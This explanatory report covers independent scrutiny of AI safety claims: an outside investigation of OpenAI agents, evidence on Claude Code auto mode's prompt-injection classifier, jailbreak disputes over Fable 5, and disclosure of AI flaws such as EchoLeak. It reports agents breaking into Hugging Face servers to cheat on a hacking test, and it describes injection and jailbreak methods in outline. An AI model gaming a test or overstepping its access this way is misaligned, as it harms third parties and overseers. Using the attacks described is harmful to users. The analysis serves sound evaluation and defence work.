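An investigation at OpenAI in the summer of 2026 shows how much a company can control an outside investigation without paying for it. In July, OpenAI agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, to cheat on a hacking test. OpenAI then invited two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research to study the agents' behaviour. Greenblatt (2026) reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that OpenAI gave them about 1,300 transcripts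 and let them talk to staff. Their agreement with OpenAI excluded the effectiveness of its safeguards from the investigation.

METR (2026) says that OpenAI set the dates the investigation would cover and initially planned a two-day visit. OpenAI later invited the researchers back twice, partly to answer their questions about how it had put the data together. Jackson and Ford (2026) quote Greenblatt in *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem* as saying that the team's understanding "shifted greatly" on its last visit, when it got a much more complete dataset. If OpenAI had kept to the original two days, the published account might have been seriously wrong.

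Jackson and Ford also object that the researchers never got to use the unreleased model behind 95% of the agents. There was too much material for three people to read, so they relied on another OpenAI model to read a lot of it, and that model had taken part in the incident. METR used about $400,000 worth of computing on the work.

OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report, according to Redwood Research. METR's statement, reposted by beSpacific (2026), says that OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions beyond what the report notes. Readers have to trust METR on this. But the report includes the unflattering finding that about 700 agents had joined the attack, so OpenAI evidently didn't use its power to hide the main findings. The report's limited scope matters more to customers, because it excluded safeguards and so can't support any claim about how well they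 work.

METR had better terms for its May report on four companies. Each company could decide which of its non-public evidence METR disclosed, but had no editorial control. METR now wants investigators of serious incidents to be able to run the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search training data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

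Interviews are useful only if employees feel free to answer, and a dispute at OpenAI has raised doubts about whether they do. In October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust" and said an investigation found they had violated clear policies on handling sensitive information. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

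The researchers reject that account. According to Korbak, he was told the reason was how he had communicated with METR, but talking to METR was his job. Balesni believes OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests. In a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, the researchers said they feared the company's communications about the dismissals had discouraged staff from disagreeing openly about safety.

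Neither side has published enough to settle who is right. OpenAI has legitimate secrets, and an employee could mishandle them while talking to an auditor. But even if OpenAI's account is correct, other employees may now hesitate to answer an auditor's questions because they don't know exactly what the three did wrong. A developer can reduce this problem by agreeing with the auditor in advance which staff may talk, what they may share and who will decide doubtful cases, and then telling its staff what was agreed.

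## When outside results contradict a published score

In August 2026, two outside results for Claude Code appeared within three weeks of each other and seemed to conflict. Trajectory Labs, a testing firm hired by Anthropic, had tried 720 times to hijack each of three Claude models in Claude Code and had never succeeded. Johann Rehberger, a security researcher who has spent years attacking AI agents, then reported an attack that worked in three or four of every five runs.

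Claude Code, an agent that edits files and runs commands on the user's computer, originally asked for approval before each such step. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) reports that users approved 93% of these requests, and argues that people who click "approve" all day stop paying close attention. Auto mode replaces most of these requests with a classifier that blocks actions that look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. Probes also screen what the agent reads. On August 7, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default a week later for new sessions on several paid plans, and published the evidence behind the decision.

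### The commissioned test

Trajectory Labs ran 72 indirect-injection scenarios that Anthropic had not seen, ten times each. An attack counted as successful if it would have caused a real user irreversible harm, such as leaked data or financial fraud. The attacks were tuned on Claude Opus 4.7, an older model that is not in the results. The firm tested two coding agents, Claude Code 2.1.205 and OpenAI's Codex 0.144.5, each the latest public version on July 17. Both agents used a browser connection that Trajectory Labs had built, which lacked the safeguards in each company's own browser extension.

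| Product and mode | Attack success rate | Implied successes |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, auto mode (Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5) | 0% for each model | 0 of 720 for each model |
| Claude Code, no permission checks (average of Anthropic's latest models) | 0.09% | About 2 of 2,160 |
| Codex, Auto-review mode (GPT-5.6 Sol) | 5.83% | 42 of 720 |
| Codex, Full Access mode (GPT-5.6 Sol) | 19.03% | 137 of 720 |

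With no permission checks, the Claude models resisted nearly every attack. If the 0.09% average covers the same three models, only about two attempts in 2,160 succeeded. Auto mode would then have had only about two successes to prevent, and a fall from two to zero could easily be luck. The test is good evidence that the models resist these attacks, but almost no evidence that the classifier works. Anthropic nearly acknowledges this when, in explaining the missing browser safeguards, it advises readers to treat the results as a measurement of the underlying model.

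Auto-review, a Codex mode with an automated check like Claude Code's, cut the number of successful attacks against GPT-5.6 Sol from 137 to 42, about 69%. The test therefore provides better evidence for OpenAI's check than for Anthropic's, even though Claude Code did better overall. The 137 successes also show that the attacks were strong enough to break a current model.

The comparison between the two products is fairly sound. Attacks tuned on Opus 4.7 should have worked better against other Claude models than against Sol, unless Anthropic had since trained away the weaknesses those models shared. All 42 successes against Codex could have come from as few as five scenarios, but even then a gap this wide would occur by chance only about 6% of the time.

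There are still some reasons to be cautious about these results. OpenAI's models did worse on browser tasks, where a customer might have had the protection of OpenAI's own extension. OpenAI also released a new version of Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published the results, and Anthropic notes that the new version could change them.

### Evidence about the classifier

Anthropic also has more direct evidence about the classifier. In one study, a research vendor had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one approval request was replaced with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%.

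Auto mode blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, while testers refused only six that auto mode had allowed. If both had reviewed every command, they would have stopped 943, barely more than auto mode did alone. Testers also became less careful over time, refusing about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

The testers had less to lose than people working on their own projects, so 13.6% may be too low for ordinary users. But Anthropic's usage data also suggest inattention. By August, users were approving 97% of requests to run a command or change a file. That rate alone would prove little, because most commands are harmless, but users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude submitted for approval.

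The 89% should also be reported with a false-alarm rate, as Anthropic had done earlier in the year. *Measuring the Permission Gate*, an outside evaluation of auto mode, cites Anthropic's figures for production traffic as a 0.4% false-alarm rate and a 17% miss rate. The evaluation used tasks in which the user's aim was clear but the limits of the agent's authority were not. It found a miss rate well above 17%, largely because the agent could do harm by editing files, which the classifier did not monitor. Much of the difference between the two miss rates came from the choice of cases.

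Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June that its safety systems had flagged, using a model to grade the harm in each. In 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of those in auto mode, the agent had done something seriously harmful that the user had not explicitly requested. This is weaker evidence than the study of paid testers because users chose their own mode, and those who kept manual approval may have been doing riskier work. The rates also cover only flagged sessions, so they depend on what triggered a flag in each mode.

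Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, ran the most demanding test of the classifier. It spent two weeks inserting synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. It gave Anthropic a set of attacks that had worked, and Anthropic strengthened the classifier, mainly by giving it more information about the environment it was protecting. Apollo then retested the classifier on attacks that Anthropic never saw. The classifier caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed, but missed about 2% of those it had previously caught.

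Across both sets of attacks, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Those figures include attacks Anthropic had seen, so the result on the withheld set is better evidence. If the miss rate on the withheld set also started at 12%, it would have ended at nearly 8%. The improvement seems to extend beyond the examples Anthropic was given, although Apollo's withheld attacks may not have been designed to beat the strengthened classifier.

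Anthropic published a 7% miss rate in the same article as its score of 0 out of 720. The article also warns that auto mode does not eliminate risk, and recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. Some of Anthropic's staff were less careful. Willison quotes Cat Wu as saying, before the results came out, that "we've pretty much mitigated every attack". Thariq Shihipar wrote that the article should have been called "defeating the lethal trifecta", which is Willison's name for an agent that has private data, reads untrusted content and can send information out. Willison wanted more independent confirmation, and doubted that any version of auto mode could stop certain attacks delivered through third-party software.

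### Rehberger's attack

Rehberger's attack on Opus 5 in auto mode appeared less than three weeks later. In the attack, the user asks Claude Code to summarise a web page, and the attacker's code ends up running on the user's computer. Rehberger tried three variants five times each, with success rates from 60% to 80%, according to The Next Web's *A researcher hijacked Claude Code*. That implies 10 or 11 successes in 15 runs. Rehberger considered the results representative of a motivated attack but not comprehensive.

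Willison (2026), in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode*, describes a few runs in which Claude noticed the intrusion and tried to stop the hostile program, but auto mode blocked the command that would have stopped it. A test that measures only whether the classifier blocks harmful actions would miss this kind of failure, because the harm came from blocking a helpful action.

Anthropic's response is known only through Rehberger, who says the company told him that the behaviour was working as designed. In his paraphrase, auto mode is a convenience feature with a best-effort classifier, not a security guarantee. Anthropic did not answer questions from The Register, which also covered the attack, and The Next Web found no public statement from the company by September 1. Rehberger's paraphrase is not a quotation from Anthropic, but it is consistent with the warning in the August article.

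If the paraphrase is accurate, customers have no security claim to test, because a successful attack cannot contradict a promise of best effort.

### Why both results can be true

The difference between the two results must come from the attacks, not from luck. Even if the true success rate were 4%, the higher of the two upper bounds for the 720 failures, an attack would work in three or more of five runs only about once in 1,700 sets of five.

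Trajectory Labs estimated an average success rate over a collection of scenarios, while Rehberger estimated the success rate of one attack, which he reported because it worked. Suppose Trajectory Labs added that attack as a 73rd scenario and it succeeded in seven of ten runs. The overall rate would rise from zero to seven in 730, or about 1%. That average might reassure a customer, even though an attacker who knew about the 73rd scenario would use that attack alone and succeed about 70% of the time.

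Five runs are enough to show that an attack works, but not to measure how often. Three successes in five are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 15% to 95%. For most customers the exact rate hardly matters, since even an attack that works 15% of the time is a serious problem if an attacker can easily repeat it. Rehberger's runs also don't show how many of his earlier ideas failed, how long he worked, or how many other people could have found the same attack. Customers would need that information to estimate how often attackers will succeed against them.

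The tests differed in other ways too. Trajectory Labs tuned its attacks on an older model, while Rehberger could adapt his to the product he was attacking. He probably used a later version of Claude Code. His demonstration opened the computer's calculator, a traditional, harmless way to show that an attacker can run code. This might not meet a literal reading of Trajectory Labs' criterion of irreversible harm, although an attacker who can open a calculator can usually do much worse.

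The attack may not have been a prompt injection. After a reader raised the point, Willison agreed that the model never followed malicious instructions from the website. Instead, the attacker arranged the environment so that a series of reasonable steps led to a bad result. If so, the attack doesn't contradict Anthropic's claim, which covers only prompt injection. But few customers would care about the distinction, because the user asked for a summary of a web page and got a stranger's program running on the computer.

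Several of Anthropic's claims still hold. In July, its models resisted all 720 attempts in auto mode, and Claude Code did better than Codex against the same attacks. The classifier also still seems much better than a tired user at catching clearly dangerous commands. Rehberger's results don't contradict this, because he did not test people. People might have done no better against his attack, because each step looked harmless. If an attack needs five approvals and a user grants each one 97% of the time, it will get through about 86% of the time.

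Auto mode is therefore still plausibly at least as safe as the average user's manual review. It may be less safe than review by someone who reads every command, but Anthropic did not test that comparison. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks turned off, and for those users auto mode adds a check.

The outside results refute Wu's statement that Anthropic had mitigated pretty much every attack and Shihipar's suggestion that it had defeated the lethal trifecta. Code running on the user's computer can generally read the user's files and send them elsewhere. The results do not refute the claim that auto mode itself reduces prompt injection, but the commissioned test barely supports it. Running Rehberger's attack with manual approval, with no checks, and against Codex would help show whether the weakness lies in the classifier, in Claude or in coding agents generally.

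Rehberger and Willison both conclude that people should run coding agents in a sandbox, an isolated environment with limited network access and no passwords or keys within reach. Anthropic offers one, which it described in March as safe but high-maintenance because each new capability needs configuring. As with other protections outside the model, the sandbox's owner can check directly what the agent can reach, although the sandbox itself can have flaws.

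### When the parties disagree about what counts

In its reported reply to Rehberger, Anthropic did not deny that the attacker's code had run. They disagreed about whether this counted as a failure of auto mode. A similar question had come up twice in June over Claude Fable 5.

Shortly after Fable 5's launch, a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator announced a jailbreak and posted screenshots of answers on cybersecurity, chemistry and explosives. Anthropic told SecurityWeek that a true jailbreak would have to bypass its core safeguards and give meaningful help with high-risk activities, such as developing a bioweapon. By that standard, persuading the model to continue after a refusal is not enough, because separate classifiers still guard against the worst requests. Anthropic also disputed the evidence, saying that some of the answers had not come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only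 general public information.

The facts were clearer in the second case. Amazon researchers reported a way around Fable 5's safeguards that got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. On June 12, after learning of the report, the US government imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and its less restricted twin, Mythos 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone. Fable 5 returned on July 1.

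Anthropic accepted that the model had produced this output. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* argued that the vulnerabilities were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them without any bypass. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) adds that every other model Anthropic tested, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit demonstration. It does not report how many tries each model needed.

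*Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Fox Business) gives a very different account, in which Amazon and five other companies found a workaround that gave access to the full cyber abilities of Anthropic's more advanced model. Anthropic says the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos.

Much of the dispute is about the success criterion, *s*, in the threat model. Amazon's researchers succeeded if *s* is 1 whenever a user gets past a safeguard, but failed if *s* is 1 only when the output gives attackers something they could not get elsewhere. The second criterion, which is Anthropic's, has an obvious advantage, since withdrawing a model does little good if attackers can get the same help from its competitors. But comparing the outputs in one report can't show what else the technique might have made the model do. Testers could investigate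 that by trying the technique on tasks that Mythos 5 can do and weaker models can't.

Anthropic's use of "jailbreak" changed during June. In its reply to Pliny, it reserved the term "true" jailbreak for those that provide dangerous help. By the end of the month, it defined a jailbreak as any technique that bypasses a model's safeguards and described the cases reported so far as minor jailbreaks. Pliny's technique would probably count under the broader definition if it worked on Fable 5 at all, because Anthropic lists training a model to refuse among its safeguards.

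Anthropic then began drafting a severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The draft, which Anthropic published in July, has five levels, from 0 to 4. It combines scores for how far a jailbreak takes attackers beyond their existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how easily they can turn it into a working attack, and how easily they can find it. A finding that scores zero for going beyond existing tools gets level 0, whatever its other scores. Based on Anthropic's account of the Amazon report, it would probably get level 0.

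The draft illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak would have been severe if it had got a model to find Log4Shell before any other tool could. The same jailbreak would get level 0 today because every scanner detects the flaw. The model's output is the same in both cases, so a severity score needs a date and a list of the tools used for comparison.

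Each time a developer releases a more capable model, the help attackers can already get increases, so later jailbreaks that provide the same help score lower on this scale, even though that help is no less harmful. The choice of comparison models can also decide the result, and a developer grading a report about its own product has an interest in finding that other models provide the same help. A grade would be more convincing if the researchers who reported the jailbreak, or a government institute, could rerun the comparison.

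## Whether to publish successful attacks

Anyone who wants to rerun such a comparison needs the jailbreak, so somebody has to decide who may have it. Suppose a researcher finds an email that makes version 4.1 of the email assistant leak private messages. The researcher can tell the maker, other developers, customers or everyone, and can choose how much to tell each of them.

### Six things to disclose

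| What the researcher discloses | Who benefits most | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| That a flaw exists | Customers, who can turn off the sending tool | Attackers learn where to look |
| How often the attack works | Customers comparing products | Attackers learn which product is weakest |
| The class of attack | Other developers, who can test for it | Skilled attackers can rebuild it |
| The working input | Anyone who wants to confirm the result | Anyone can use it until a fix arrives |
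| The full data set | Researchers, and developers who train on it | Models learn the test, and attackers get many examples |
| The tool that generated the attacks | Developers testing their own products | Attackers can make new attacks when the old ones stop working |

People often defend publishing one detail of a successful attack, such as the text of the email, with a reason that supports publishing another, such as the success rate. Customers need to know the risk, which is a good reason to publish the success rate but not the text. The danger of copycats is a good reason to withhold the text, but not to hide the fact that the attack worked.

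### Arguments for publication

Customers can't weigh a risk they don't know about. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) argue that confidentiality agreements keep policymakers and the public from knowing the extent of misuse risks and how quickly developers respond. Both have a stake in the matter, since Barton-Cooper finds and reports jailbreaks and Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for developers. But part of their remedy is modest, because it doesn't require publishing a working prompt. They want statistics on how many jailbreaks people find in each model, how severe they are and how long the fixes take.

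Publication also warns other developers whose products share the flaw. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *FLARE-AI*, found little evidence that AI developers share the reports they receive with competitors, even when the competitors' models could plausibly have the same weakness. The best argument against publishing on these grounds is that developers can warn each other privately. Anthropic's *Reporting structure for vulnerabilities* endorses a process for doing this, and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has brokered an information-sharing agreement among members including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. But outsiders don't know how much the members share, and a small company that builds an email assistant on somebody else's model is unlikely to be a member.

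Describing a class of attack in public doesn't guarantee that developers will fix it. In July 2025, *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* described attacks that imitate a model's own reasoning. An early version of GPT-Red, OpenAI's automated attacker, later found what seems to be the same class. According to OpenAI, these attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time against GPT-5.1, which came out months after the paper. They succeeded less than 10% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had trained on attacks that GPT-Red generated. A large supply of working examples was therefore probably more useful to OpenAI than the description, which is an argument for giving developers the full data as well as the name of the class.

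Outsiders who want to check a published score also need working inputs and transcripts, though a vetted auditor can examine these without releasing them.

The last argument is that publication forces developers to act. Longpre and colleagues cite research on conventional software in which disclosure by outsiders greatly sped up the release of patches. A private report can be easier to ignore. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI, then called xAI, about a jailbreak that worked on a wide range of harmful requests, with redacted evidence that the model had given instructions for a chemical weapon. By August 2026, Barton-Cooper had received only an automated response.

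Google does not think disclosure programmes are the right way to handle jailbreaks, because fixing them "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". If fixes do take that long, publishing an attack pressures a company that can't respond quickly and gives attackers a technique that will keep working. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks using only a few examples.

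Anthropic's response to the Amazon report on Fable 5 gives some support to both sides. Within three weeks of the government's order, Anthropic had trained a classifier that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. But the classifier also blocked harmless coding requests more often, and the 99% figure applies only to the technique in the report.

### Arguments against publication

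Attacks on one model often work on others. In the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, this was especially true of attacks that beat Claude Opus 4.5, the most robust model. Dziemian (2026), in *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know*, concludes that an attacker who breaks the most robust model can probably break all of them. Publishing such an attack could endanger the customers of all nine companies whose models were in the competition, though most of those companies would have had no part in the decision. Because the companies also need to know about the attack, transfer is a reason to disclose it to them privately instead of publishing it.

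Fixes can take months. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let a phishing email extract data from the user's inbox. A researcher reported it in February 2024, and Microsoft fixed it in July. Publishing the working email in March would have left Copilot's users exposed for months. For a model that people can download, the exposure may never end, because the developer can't fix copies that others already have.

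Supporters of publication can answer that secrecy achieves little if attackers already have the technique. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite research by one of them that combined simple, public techniques and found tens to hundreds of broadly effective jailbreaks in two of four leading models. An attacker who can do the same gains little from seeing one more jailbreak. This argument is weaker for an attack that took experts months to develop. Even Barton-Cooper and Gleave consider it unsafe to post a powerful jailbreak openly before the developer has fixed it.

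In Anthropic's draft severity scale, a jailbreak that is already public gets the highest score for discoverability, while one that takes months of specialist work, or that a trusted reporter keeps confidential, gets zero. This makes sense for a measure of real-world risk, but it means publishing a jailbreak can raise its severity. If a developer ignores a private report and the researcher eventually publishes, the developer can blame the researcher for part of the resulting severity.

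Published attacks also spoil tests, since developers may train on them. The organisers of Gray Swan's first large competition gave this as one reason for a private leaderboard, along with preventing "active misuse". But protecting the test doesn't require keeping attacks secret for long. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), about a model from the developer Reflection, lists six rounds of the Arena between late 2025 and August 2026. Publishing attacks from an early round now would do little harm to the benchmark but could still harm people who use older models.

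### How coordinated disclosure works

Coordinated disclosure is a long-standing compromise in software security between publishing a flaw immediately and never publishing it. The researcher first tells the affected developer about the flaw, then publishes after an agreed time. This has traditionally been up to a few months, and 90 days is a common limit. The deadline gives the developer time to write a patch and a reason not to delay, because the researcher may publish once it passes, even if the patch isn't ready.

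The flaw usually gets a CVE number, and developers can apply to assign these numbers for their own products. OpenAI does this, and its policy (OpenAI, 2025) is to aim to acknowledge a report within three business days. It often reserves a number as soon as it has confirmed the flaw. While OpenAI works on a fix, it keeps the number out of the public catalogue and asks the researcher to keep the flaw confidential. The two sides then agree when to publish. Because publication waits for a fix, this policy puts less pressure on OpenAI than a 90-day limit would.

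When a flaw affects several companies, a coordinator can contact them all. The best-known coordinator is CERT/CC at Carnegie Mellon University, which has done this since 1988. It passes the report to the companies, helps them agree on fixes and a publication date, and publishes an advisory, so no single company can suppress the finding indefinitely.

### EchoLeak

Aim Security published the details of EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot recorded as CVE-2025-32711, only after Microsoft had fixed it. The flaw could have let an outsider take sensitive data from Copilot without the user clicking on anything. According to SiliconANGLE's *Aim Security details first known AI zero-click exploit targeting Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2025), Aim found the flaw and reported it to Microsoft in January 2025. GCVE (2025), a public vulnerability database, shows that Microsoft reserved the CVE number on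 April 9. Information Security Buzz reported that Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May, so customers had nothing to install. On June 11, Microsoft published the CVE record and Aim released the details. Microsoft said nobody had exploited the flaw in real attacks, according to SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*.

The process took more than four months, well over the common 90-day limit, but Aim kept the details private until the flaw was fixed. It helped that one company controlled the product and could repair it for everyone at once, and that the harm, unauthorized access to data, was familiar.

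The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) is a standard scale that rates severity from 0 to 10. Microsoft scored EchoLeak at 9.3 (critical), while the US National Vulnerability Database scored it at 7.5 (high). Both published their reasoning in a standard code, which shows where they differed. Microsoft judged that the damage could spread beyond the vulnerable component and that an attacker might alter some data, and the database's analysts disagreed on both points. Anthropic and the US government had no such shared scale when they disagreed about Fable 5.

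Some parts of the old system for disclosing software flaws suited EchoLeak, a flaw in Copilot, less well. Its CVE record has only a dash where the affected versions would normally be listed, because Copilot is a hosted service and customers don't choose a version. They also can't check whether they had the flaw or inspect the repair. The same flaw in a service hosted by OpenAI might never have received a CVE number, because OpenAI generally doesn't reserve them for flaws on its servers.

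The record also lists EchoLeak as a flaw in one product. Willison (2025), in *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, calls it an extended variant of attacks already seen in a dozen products. One was Copilot, where Microsoft had fixed the earlier email attack six months before Aim found EchoLeak. Unlike EchoLeak, the earlier attack needed a click, so the fix may have worked as intended. But a closely related attack was still possible, and Microsoft hadn't prevented it despite public descriptions of the general problem.

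### Where AI flaws don't fit

Jailbreaks fit the old system much less well than EchoLeak did. Researchers first have trouble finding somewhere to report them. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) examined 264 companies that sell AI products and found that 96 had no channel for reporting flaws and only 48 mentioned AI flaws in their policies. Prompt injection was in scope 71% of the time and jailbreaks 27%. The difference makes sense under the conventional definition of a vulnerability, because an injection that leaks a mailbox breaks a security rule and has a victim, whereas a jailbreak produces text that the user asked for. OpenAI also excludes jailbreaks from its CVE policy and directs researchers to other channels.

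A jailbreak that works on five companies' models has no single responsible developer. The security newsletter *Policy Pulse* (2026) describes jailbreaks that work across many requests as coordination problems rather than one company's bugs. A researcher who wants to warn all five companies has to report to each one separately, and the first company's confidentiality terms may forbid contacting the other four.

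It is also unclear when a jailbreak counts as fixed. In conventional disclosure, the details become reasonably safe to publish once the flaw is patched. Longpre and colleagues note that a model has no sharp line between an exploitable state and a safe one, because its behaviour is probabilistic. Anthropic's new classifier reduced the success rate of Amazon's technique to below 1%, but not to zero. Anthropic says that what still gets through isn't detailed enough to help an attacker, which would make publication safe. If the attempts that still succeed produced instructions for a weapon, publication would be dangerous, because an attacker could keep trying until one worked.

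Companies also disagree about which jailbreaks are serious. Most companies grade jailbreak reports against private criteria, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave warn that a finding one company considers critical may hardly interest another. Anthropic's draft severity scale could help, but it covers only cybersecurity.

### One report for many developers

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre and others, 2025) responded to these problems by calling for standard flaw reports and shared disclosure. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) describes how a coordination centre for such disclosure could work. Researchers would submit reports on a standard template with tags, and organisations would subscribe to the tags that concern them. Meta, for example, would receive every report tagged with the name of one of its Llama models, and a government agency could subscribe to reports about cybersecurity.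 Researchers would follow agreed rules of engagement and have legal protection in return.

FLARE-AI is an attempt to build part of this. Longpre and colleagues first compared 12 existing reporting systems and consulted 49 experts. Three of the systems let people report anonymously. One of OpenAI's forms had seven fields, the fewest, while a form from MITRE, which oversees CVE numbering, had the most, at 53. Most forms asked for the model's name but not for details such as its version or how the researcher accessed it, which developers need to reproduce a flaw. Only two asked whether the researcher had published the flaw or was about to, although recipients considered this critical for deciding what to fix first.

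The FLARE-AI form has six required fields and up to 24 optional ones. The first questions cover whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone could exploit it maliciously, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material, which can be illegal even to possess as evidence. The answers determine the remaining questions. The software then produces a report that other programs can read and suggests recipients based on the product involved. For the leaking email assistant, these might include the assistant's maker, the model's developer, CERT/CC and a public incident database. The researcher decides who receives the report, or can download it without sending it to anyone. The system doesn't store reports by default, since a central collection of unfixed flaws would attract attackers.

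This removes much of the paperwork, but it can't make a developer read the report, agree on how severe the flaw is or fix it by a certain date. Longpre and colleagues tested prototypes with security researchers, who used them to report real flaws they had found earlier. The team has not yet measured whether the system leads to more reports or faster repairs.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent clearinghouse that would grade each jailbreak on a common scale, notify all affected developers and relevant government bodies at the same time, and let the researcher publish after a limited period. It would also pay rewards from a fund supported by the developers. That funding could make the clearinghouse reluctant to offend them, but published grading criteria and an appeals process would reduce the risk.

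### What organisers and developers chose

The Arena's organisers published success rates, descriptions of attack strategies and the software for running the test, but withheld most of the attack texts. To prevent misuse, they described the templates that worked most widely only in outline. They gave all the data to the UK and US governments' institutes, and gave each partner company the attacks on its own models and on open-weight models, which anyone can download.

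This arrangement protects the benchmark because no company can train on the whole set. But it also means that OpenAI, for example, did not receive the attacks written for Claude Opus 4.5, even though at least 44% of them worked on each OpenAI model tested. Other developers most need to see the attacks that transfer best. The organisers could have shared half of those and kept the rest for testing.

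The organisers published 95 attacks that had worked on the open-weight model Qwen3 VL but on none of the closed models. Dziemian calls these safe to publish because they don't compromise proprietary systems. Publishing them is less safe for people who use Qwen, whose developer, Alibaba, is not among the organisers' named partners. The attacks may also work on other open-weight models. And if the organisers tried each attack only once per model, an attack that works 5% of the time on a closed model would have had a 95% chance of failing in the test and appearing harmless to that model.

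OpenAI withheld a tool, GPT-Red, rather than a set of attacks. It says it keeps GPT-Red separate from the models it deploys so that attackers can't use its malicious abilities. The case for secrecy is stronger for GPT-Red than for any single attack, since it could break nearly every model it faced, up to and including GPT-5.5, and few attackers could afford to train an equivalent. The drawback is that other developers can't test their products with it, and outsiders can't check the scores OpenAI bases on it. OpenAI could reduce this problem without releasing GPT-Red by running it on other companies' products at their request. It has already disclosed the flaws GPT-Red found in an office vending machine run by another company's agent. It announced those results while new safeguards were still being tested, which is earlier than coordinated disclosure would normally allow, though the stakes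 were small.

Bug bounties have some of the strictest terms. The table shows the rules for three programmes in 2026.

| Programme | What participants may publish | Whether they may tell other developers |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, biological jailbreaks | That the programme exists and that they take part | Only with Anthropic's consent |
| OpenAI, biological jailbreaks | No prompts, outputs, findings or communications | Not clearly permitted |
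| Anthropic, cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 | Their findings, once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic | Yes |

Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* pays up to $35,000 for a new jailbreak that works across a set of harmful biological questions. Participants may not disclose a jailbreak without permission, even after Anthropic has fixed it, but Anthropic may publish anything they submit. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) had similar confidentiality rules. In July, OpenAI (2026) turned it into a permanent private programme, doubled the top reward to $50,000 and kept the confidentiality agreement. Katie Moussouris, who created Microsoft's first bug bounty, has asked why anyone would sign such an agreement just to tell an organisation what is wrong with it.

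One argument for secrecy is that these jailbreaks could help someone build a biological weapon, and a technique that no longer works on Claude may still work on another company's model. That justifies keeping the prompt secret after a fix, but not hiding that someone found a jailbreak or how long the repair took, since neither helps an attacker. The risk to other models is also a strong reason to tell the companies that make them, which participants can't do without Anthropic's consent. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose agreements that would keep full prompts and harmful outputs confidential but let researchers warn governments and other affected developers and, after a fix or a set period, describe their work in general terms.

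Anthropic's cyber programme shows that a developer can accept most of these terms. It requires no confidentiality agreement, but it pays nothing. A researcher who finds one jailbreak that helps with hacking and another that helps with biological weapons in the same model can therefore warn other developers about the first, but needs permission to warn them about the second. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the cyber programme's openness to the pressure on Anthropic after the government's action against Fable 5, rather than to any difference in the severity of the risk.

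## Assurance arguments, standards and law

Customers of the email assistant rarely have one decisive test. The maker may offer a red-team result, code that limits what the assistant can do, a monitoring system and several months without a known leak. An assurance case is a written argument that links a claim to evidence like this and states what would defeat the claim.

Operators of nuclear plants and offshore oil platforms have long written assurance arguments, usually called "safety cases". The international standard ISO/IEC/IEEE 15026-2 specifies which parts an assurance case must have but sets no requirements for the quality of their contents, so a case can conform and still be unconvincing.

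*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) sets out a safety case for a hypothetical AI developer. A red team measures how much effort it takes to get round the model's safeguards. The developer combines that measurement with estimates of how many people would attempt something harmful and how many would give up, to work out how much risk remains. The developer could not judge from the red team's result alone whether the risk was acceptable.

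### A case for the email assistant

Suppose the maker claims that version 4.1 of its assistant, with its filter on, leaks private data for fewer than one attack goal in a hundred when a stranger may send 50 emails per goal. The maker argues that the assistant resists most hostile emails, that code blocks the main route by which data could leave, and that staff will notice most of what remains.

| Evidence | What it contributes | What would defeat it |
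|---|---|---|
| Test: adaptive attackers fail on all 300 goals, but succeed with the defences off | An upper bound of about 1% on the share of goals achieved | Real attackers with better methods, or a new version |
| Limit: code sends messages only to addresses the user has approved | Protection that doesn't depend on the model's judgement | Another way for data to leave, or a bug in the code |
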